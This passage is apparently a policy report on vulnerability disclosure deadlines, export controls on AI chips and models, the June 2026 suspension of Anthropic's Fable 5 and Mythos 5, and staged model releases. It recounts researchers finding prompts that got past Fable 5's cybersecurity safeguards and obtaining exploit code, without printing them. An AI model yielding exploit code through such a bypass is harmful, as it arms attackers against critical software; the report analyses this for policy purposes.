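The studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart began with flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep secret, which were probably harder than average to find. They could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so a flaw that a foreign intelligence agency had also found and kept quiet about still looked secret. Herr and his coauthors counted duplicate reports to popular projects, where many people search the same code with similar tools, often for a reward. Their method therefore finds more overlap, but mostly between people who report what they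 find. Neither study measured how often attackers hold a flaw that a defender has found.

If rediscovery happens at a steady 5.7% a year, there is a 1% to 2% chance that someone else will disclose a flaw during a 90-day embargo, and about a 25% chance that someone else will disclose one that a spy agency keeps for five years. At 15% to 20% a year, the five-year chance is 56% to 67%. On the Android figure, one embargo in five fails within 90 days. The higher the rate, the harder it is to justify long deadlines and government stockpiles, and the stronger the case for telling the vendor quickly and publishing soon.

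### What three governments require

The United States government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep secret the software flaws its agencies find. It published the current charter in 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it, and a board from intelligence, law enforcement, defense and civilian departments weighs the flaw's use for spying or military operations against the danger to everyone who runs the software. Board members vote if they can't agree, and each year they review any decision to keep a flaw secret.

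The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, so an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret bears a heavy burden of persuasion. But the board meets in secret, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies the standard, and no vendor or user is present to challenge the evidence. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but did not say how many it kept secret.

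The board also has to consider theft, which neither rediscovery estimate includes. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years. Someone stole the agency's code for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used that code and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

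Since September 2021, vendors in China have had to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it, usually long before there is a patch. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before it is patched or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, reportedly because the company had been slow to inform it of a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. An Alibaba engineer had told the program's maintainers first. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain Chinese state hackers' greater use of unpatched flaws, but it is hard to prove where any particular attack came from.

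The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty. Since September 11, 2026, a vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Security experts had objected to an earlier draft because governments would accumulate a list of unpatched flaws that spies might use or steal. Limiting the duty to flaws under attack reduces that danger, since at least one attacker already knows about each of them. The response team can also delay passing on a report for security reasons.

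None of the three governments sets a fixed date for publication. Their rules mainly determine which officials learn of a flaw before the public does.

### AI-found flaws in 2026

The deadline system rested on the assumption that finding a serious flaw was slow, skilled work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners in that early-access program had found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and May 22, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, disclose and patch them. Microsoft's July security update covered 622 flaws, plus 427 in the code behind its browser, according to Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026).

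Anthropic also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) is the source for the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) is the source for the November figures.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
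| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, new reports outnumbered new patches by more than six to one. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The share patched is low partly because many reports were recent. Some reports were probably also mistaken, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. But by November, all 1,596 reports from the May count were more than 90 days old. Even if every known patch had fixed a flaw from that group, about 60% of the group would still have been unpatched. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the low share strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic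 fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can eventually compare it with the details.

Many more flaws have no deadline, because the countdown starts only when someone reports the flaw. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. If the rest are real at anywhere near that rate, tens of thousands of flaws are still unreported.

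Anthropic has also let some of its own deadlines pass. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed in June that ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still secret, with 168 more due within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some overdue reports of serious flaws were still unpublished, and gave maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors have less reason to hurry if they expect the finder to wait.

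### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic and Project Zero have nevertheless decided to shorten their deadlines, mainly because rediscovery has become more common. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers can search just as quickly.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
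|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 45 days | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |
| More time | By negotiation | Rare exceptions, mostly for hardware | Usually 14 days, if the vendor is making progress |
| If a patch comes early | Can change the date case by case | Still publishes at the deadline | Usually waits 30 days before giving full technical details |

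Project Zero has dropped the grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of security. Anthropic still waits so that people have time to install the fix, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The case for waiting depends on whether any attackers still need the published details. GLM-5.3 can build attacks cheaply from public Firefox fixes, which suggests that many attackers soon won't need those details.

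Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws and usually accepts the maintainer's opinion of their severity. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. In the model above, though, a more harmful flaw has a higher *L*, which shortens the best patch time even if *q* stays the same. Severity therefore seems a reasonable basis for a deadline, at least where people can judge it consistently.

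Project Zero is phasing in its changes because vendors warned that an abrupt cut would leave users exposed. Some also said that engineers would fix flaws that had strict deadlines before more dangerous flaws that didn't, or might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

Linux has gone further and now asks people who find flaws with AI to report them openly to the relevant maintainers. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, said in May that such flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Several researchers tend to find the same flaw at once, often on the same day, according to the project's documentation, which Slashdot quotes. If that is typical, both of the 2017 rediscovery estimates are far too low for flaws that AI can find.

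### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to coordinate the extra reports. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse in June 2026, and White House (2026) announced its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department houses it, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle collects reports from government and industry, ranks the most urgent, and tries to keep organizations from searching the same code twice. Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that officials added software in August to screen and organize submissions.

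Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), and officials can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* raised questions about who would run the program and how it would protect the data. A central store of unpatched flaws is valuable to thieves, which was also the objection to the European draft. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown but the program might help organizations decide what to patch first. The launch announcement gave no figures for flaws received or patched, so it is hard to judge whether Gold Eagle has sped anything up.

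### When finding is faster than fixing

A deadline works by giving a vendor a reason to spend more on fixing flaws. This makes sense for a large company that has been putting off the expense, but it helps much less if the maintainer is a volunteer who is already fixing flaws as fast as possible.

Suppose a maintainer receives reports of 30 flaws a month and can fix 10. Under a 90-day deadline, finders will eventually publish at least 20 unpatched flaws every month. A 30-day deadline leads to the same number two months sooner. The number falls only if the maintainer fixes flaws faster or finders report fewer.

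Project Zero used to defend publishing unpatched flaws by saying that there were few of them and that turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill. AI has weakened both points. Mitra and Ransbotham's results also suggest that publishing many flaws together is particularly dangerous.

If attackers are finding the same flaws, making them easier to fix is better than keeping them secret for longer. Anthropic sends suggested patches where it can and offers some maintainers free use of its models. It also agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending many reports. This eases the load on maintainers, but Anthropic then holds the remaining flaws for longer, with no disclosure deadline on them. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not displace a process based on human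 judgment and trust. That process will need many more people, or much better automatic checking, to keep up with the reports.

Users also cause delays. Sultan (2026) reports Verizon's finding in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* that organizations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the flaws detected from an official list of flaws that attackers were using. Even when a vendor meets every deadline, most of its customers can remain exposed because they haven't installed the fix.

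The deadline therefore still seems useful for pressuring vendors with money and staff, and 30 days may be reasonable for them if AI has made patches much easier to produce. But when a volunteer project has a thousand open reports, the same deadline mostly shifts the risk to users, who had no say in the date and can't write the patch themselves.

### A similar process for AI capabilities

A proposal from June 2024 would adapt coordinated disclosure to dangerous capabilities of AI models. A developer or outside researcher who discovered such a capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies best placed to respond, giving them as much time as possible to prepare before the public found out. In one example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks,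 and officials use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Reporting dangerous capabilities would be harder than reporting software flaws. A finder can usually prove a software flaw is real with a working demonstration, but experts consulted for the proposal complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Developers might send the coordinator too many reports to avoid liability, or too few. The proposal leaves the problem of testing for these capabilities to others.

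Many capabilities also have no equivalent of the vendor's patch. Preparing for a model that helps design pathogens might mean developing vaccines or changing how laboratories sell DNA, which takes years and involves many organizations. A 90-day deadline would be far too short, but without a deadline the coordinator could delay acting on reports indefinitely, as software vendors did before 2000.

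## How export licensing assigns the burden

An exporter who needs a license and hears nothing can't ship, whereas someone who finds a security flaw publishes it if the disclosure deadline passes and nobody has acted. Export officials decide which items need a license and how skeptically to treat each application, and they can change that level of skepticism overnight.

### The route to a license

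Most exports from the United States need no license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules for dual-use items, and an exporter works through four questions:

1. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? The list describes goods, software and technical data, mostly by performance, and gives a reason for each control, such as national security.
2. Does that reason apply to the destination? The same item may need a license for one country but not for its neighbor.
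3. Does an exception cover the shipment? Some low-value shipments qualify, for example.
4. Does the exporter know of a forbidden use or user, or has BIS warned of one? If so, even an unlisted item may need a license.

An exporter has nothing to prove unless the export needs a license, in which case the exporter must apply and describe the item, the buyer and the intended use. The Commerce Department then consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can in principle reach the president.

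Before refusing a license, BIS must explain why and give the applicant 20 days to reply. The applicant can also appeal within the department. Going to court is harder, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. An exporter can usually argue only that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

### What a review policy changes

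The regulations set a review policy for each kind of application, which largely determines what happens to the doubtful ones.

| Review policy | If officials can't tell whether the buyer will misuse the item | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | License | A complete application that draws no serious objection |
| Case-by-case review | Depends on the officials | Enough evidence to persuade them |
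| Presumption of denial | No license | A good reason for an exception |
| Policy of denial | No license | Usually, a change of policy |

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy 500 advanced chips. It has never knowingly supplied the military, but it rents computers to firms whose owners are hard to trace. Officials think there is a 5% to 25% chance that the army will end up using the chips, and they can't narrow that range. Since nobody has shown whether the army will use them, the company gets the chips under a presumption of approval but not under a presumption of denial.

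Case-by-case review mostly leaves the burden of persuasion unassigned, even though it sounds like a neutral compromise. Two officials could both follow the policy and reach opposite decisions, one refusing because of the 25% and the other approving because of the 5%.

### The 2026 chip rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports of some AI chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or less advanced chips, if they are already on sale in the United States. President Trump had announced in December that he would allow such sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the government, according to JD Supra. The H200's capabilities had not changed when the rule took effect on January 15, but BIS could now approve a buyer with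 an unremarkable record that it would normally have refused before.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the rule's other conditions, which include certifications that American supply is sufficient, testing by an independent American laboratory, and safeguards on who uses the chips remotely. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers. The exporter has a heavy burden of production, but meeting it only qualifies the exporter for case-by-case review. The laboratory can verify a chip's performance and security, but not what the buyer's customers will do with it. Those customers might only rent time on the chips and can change every month, so evidence about them is harder to produce than a laboratory result and goes out of date sooner.

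The policy also depends on where the shipment starts. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the same chips still face a presumption of denial if they come from another country. An H200 shipped to a Shanghai company from California therefore gets a more favorable review than one shipped to the same company from Singapore. BIS can probably check shipments from the United States more easily, but the chip is equally useful to the company either way.

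Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Such a benefit can justify accepting more risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk has fallen.

### The exemption for published research

American export rules don't apply to information that is already public, or to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. An engineer may need a license to email controlled technical data to one foreign colleague, but a scientist can publish fundamental research worldwide without a license. The exemption protects open science, in keeping with the 1985 policy on federally funded research. It applies because the results are public, and nobody has to show first that they are harmless.

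Encryption tested this principle in the United States. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995.

The district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. The government then moved control of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules exempted printed source code but not the same code on the internet. Anyone could mail a book of code to a foreign reader, who could then type it into a computer.

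In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Under that test, a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to enforce a ban, and has the burden of proof there. The encryption rules failed the test because officials could delay some applications indefinitely and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for operating computers, and that requiring a license for it was therefore not primarily a restriction on speech.

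The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. In January 2000 the government changed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the courts never finally decided whether an export agency can require a license to publish code.

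In the Dutch case, the government said Ron Fouchier needed an export license to send his paper on H5N1 influenza to *Science* in Washington, because European Union rules control technology related to dangerous pathogens. He applied under protest in April 2012 and soon received the license. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed it.

The European rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information "in the public domain", but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem decided neither exemption applied to Fouchier's H5N1 research. The rules define basic research as work not primarily aimed at a practical goal, and the judges thought learning how H5N1 could spread through the air was a practical goal. Fouchier had used known methods, but his combination of them and his results were new and therefore not yet public.

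This reading makes the public-domain exemption almost useless to someone with a new result, because the result qualifies only after it is published. The American exemption also covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign editor for publication. Yoshihiro Kawaoka could therefore presumably send his H5N1 paper from Wisconsin to *Nature* in London without a license, while Fouchier needed one to send his from the Netherlands to the United States.

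In 2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam set aside the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the paper had needed a license. The judges held that Erasmus had nothing left to gain from the case because it had already received a license. A scientist who wants a clear answer might therefore have to be refused a license first, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

### Control of model weights

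The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted organizations access. The rule did not apply to open weights. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain a model after publication.

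This made some sense for models that were already public, but it also let a developer avoid the licensing requirement by publishing a new model. The developer might need a license to send the weights to a single foreign company but would not need one to release them to everyone. A rule based on danger alone would probably have required a license for the public release instead.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, though guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still refers to a policy of "non-enforcement". Either way, no rule controlling model weights was in force when the government decided in June 2026 to stop foreigners from using an American model.

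### The Fable 5 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

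Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found prompts that got past the safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic what they had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

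At 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe, a source at the company told Axios. The models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

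This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a license for something it could previously export without one. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters take effect at once, without public comment, so BIS can change the default from publishing to withholding the same day. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according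 to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable. He said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Another source said that Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 release several times without hearing an objection, but an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get the release delayed.

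Amazon's finding may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic added about 50 organizations to an approved list of Mythos users. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said nobody raised this in the talks about Fable. That suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable's safeguards is no obvious reason to take a less restricted model away from vetted partners.

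### Whether rival models had the same weakness

Anthropic's main defense was that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Eight models, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

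Officials did not impose similar controls on the other models. One official told Axios that they weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

Anthropic was measuring the marginal risk of what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which seems to have been close to zero, while the government was worried about what else someone might obtain. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, explains that Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so a bypass that worked on every kind of request would have given the public all of Mythos's capabilities. A similar weakness in Haiku would matter much less because Haiku can do less.

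The most useful test would have been to try Amazon's technique on tasks that Mythos can do and rival models can't. Anthropic reported on June 30 that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe the tests behind that conclusion. The government published no tests. The R Street Institute objected that officials would have treated rival models the same way if the concern were genuine. The objection would be stronger if the rivals had been as capable as Mythos.

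On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter what standard of proof he had used and whether he had tested other models against it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In August five senators were still asking the administration for its criteria.

### Who reviewed the evidence

Kessler told a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the model-testing center, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

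Commerce could impose the license requirement without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, but they would normally have reviewed any application from Anthropic before Commerce granted a license. The House members also asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law he had cited for controlling emerging technology.

Once the models were down, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices joined the technical talks, and various agency heads approved the changes before the models returned, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). An earlier review might have identified the disagreement over rival models before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

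### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable's users send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. It is therefore unclear whether anything has been exported.

Lutnick cited two powers in his letter, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for worrying about those services but no precedent for using that power against every foreign person.

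BIS had also written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law probably didn't cover remote access, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

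The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is easier than reconstructing source code.

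Commerce could also argue that some of the answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. But this argument would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop such answers, which is the factual question in dispute.

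According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic might have been able to use the exemption for published software. The exemption seems a poor fit, because the company had offered public access to Fable without publishing the software. A developer that released the weights of an equally capable model would have a better claim to the exemption, even though nobody could withdraw the model once released.

On June 23, Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes Legion as a user of Anthropic's models. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on the merits less likely, much as the 2000 rule change did in Bernstein's case.

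### The case for acting quickly

Officials had reasons to hurry. A bypass can spread online within hours, and an ordinary regulation would have taken months to write. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could also shut off access and restore it later. If Sacks's account is right, officials made a milder request first.

A rough calculation supports a short suspension. If Fable would have been useful for about a year before a better model replaced it, an 18-day shutdown lost about 5% of its benefit. Suppose there was also a 10% chance that the bypass was serious. The shutdown was then worthwhile if the harm from 18 days of misuse would have outweighed half a year of Fable's benefits. That is a lot of harm, but not absurd for a model that can find and exploit flaws in critical software.

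The loss fell largely on people who had not caused the problem, including companies that had built products on Fable and security teams in allied countries. The five senators noted in their letter that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Investors may have expected customers to look for models that Washington couldn't switch off.

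The need to act quickly also doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic so little evidence. Anthropic says officials had offered only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. It had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, but the letter gave no details that would confirm this. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that even if the decision was justified, the company had no due process and the law was not designed for such a case. Judge Warren also acted first in the *Progressive* case, but he held a hearing 17 days later and published his reasons. Lutnick could have restricted access immediately and scheduled a hearing for the following week. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

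### What changed in 18 days

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Reddie. The controls on Fable stayed in place. On June 30 he withdrew all the controls, and Fable was available again the next day.

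| | June 12 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same |
| Amazon's technique | Worked | A new filter blocks it in over 99% of cases |
| Comparison with rivals | Anthropic said other public models could match the results | Anthropic named the models it had tested |
| Government tests of the safeguards | Some, before the launch | CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards |
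| Other ways around the safeguards | Anthropic expected some to exist | Anthropic still expected some |
| Promises to the government | Existing cooperation on testing | Three written commitments |

The clearest new evidence was about the repair, a filter that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique and that government specialists had tested. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first changes as not good enough. This suggests they applied some standard, though nobody has published it.

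According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, the June 12 order looks harder to justify, though safeguards can stop nearly every attack and still have one gap that worries the NSA.

The public record contains no new evidence that Fable was less capable than officials had feared, or that there were no other ways around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that officials at first reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many outside experts considered such safeguards impossible, so either the reports were wrong or officials settled for less.

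Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

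The known facts best fit a standard under which Anthropic had to block the reported bypass, let the government check the repair, and promise to cooperate if another appeared. That seems reasonable for a model whose developer can change its safeguards at any time. If Lutnick had set out this standard on June 12, Anthropic could have started working toward it that evening. The repair also inconvenienced users, because the new filter interrupts harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sends them to a weaker model.

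Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he gave no criteria or appeal procedure. A June 2 executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but Kessler told the House committee that developers who avoid the order's voluntary process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal". At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers on June 26, and there was no public sign that it had received a letter.

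## How AI developers stage a release

OpenAI first staged a release seven years before GPT-5.6, without any request from the government, for a model that now looks harmless.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model could continue almost any passage of text, often coherently for several paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. The company therefore published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It said the decision might be wrong and promised to discuss it again in six months.

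OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on November 5. Meanwhile, it looked for signs of misuse and gave the larger versions to outside researchers. Irene Solaiman and colleagues describe the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Readers in a Cornell study rated the credibility of the full model's output at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse.

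The small difference in credibility was a good reason to finish the release. The Brown students' copy had also been available since August, so withholding the original no longer protected much. The lack of misuse was weaker evidence, because for most of those nine months the public didn't have the most convincing version.

Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Hugh Zhang, writing in *The Gradient*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that people learned to doubt photographs because they knew anyone could edit one.

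If the alarm over GPT-2 was false, it did little harm, since few people outside research had much use for the model in 2019. The damage to OpenAI's credibility may have lasted longer, because critics could bring up GPT-2 whenever a laboratory called a later model dangerous.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could hold back larger versions but could not withdraw those it had already released. In June 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. It said this would let it cut off people who misused the model, and that selling access would help pay for research. Both reasons still apply to hosted models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is restricting one for safety or for profit.

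### Five steps and what a developer can undo

Developers now mostly stage access rather than size. The usual steps are these:

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the AI agents they run | All authorized access | Damage the model has done, or stolen weights |
| Selected partners | Organizations the developer has chosen | A partner's access | What the partner has learned or leaked |
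| Hosted access with safeguards | Almost anyone with an account | Access; it can also tighten the safeguards | Answers people have already received |
| Relaxed access for vetted users | Approved people with a particular need | A user's exemption | Answers given with fewer safeguards |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run them | Nothing | The weights, even if users remove the safeguards |

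A developer can skip steps or run several at once, and many models never reach the last step. Taking back access gets harder as more people depend on a model. A developer can end one partner's access privately, but Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June broke other companies' products.

A developer that hosts a model can argue that its safeguards work. Publishing the weights requires different evidence, because the developer has to assume that somebody will remove those safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It published the weights after concluding that even those copies stayed below its threshold for requiring extra safeguards.

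### How test results become release conditions

AI companies set the thresholds for release in safety policies that they write for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Under each policy, the company describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards that must be in place before the company releases a model with that capability.

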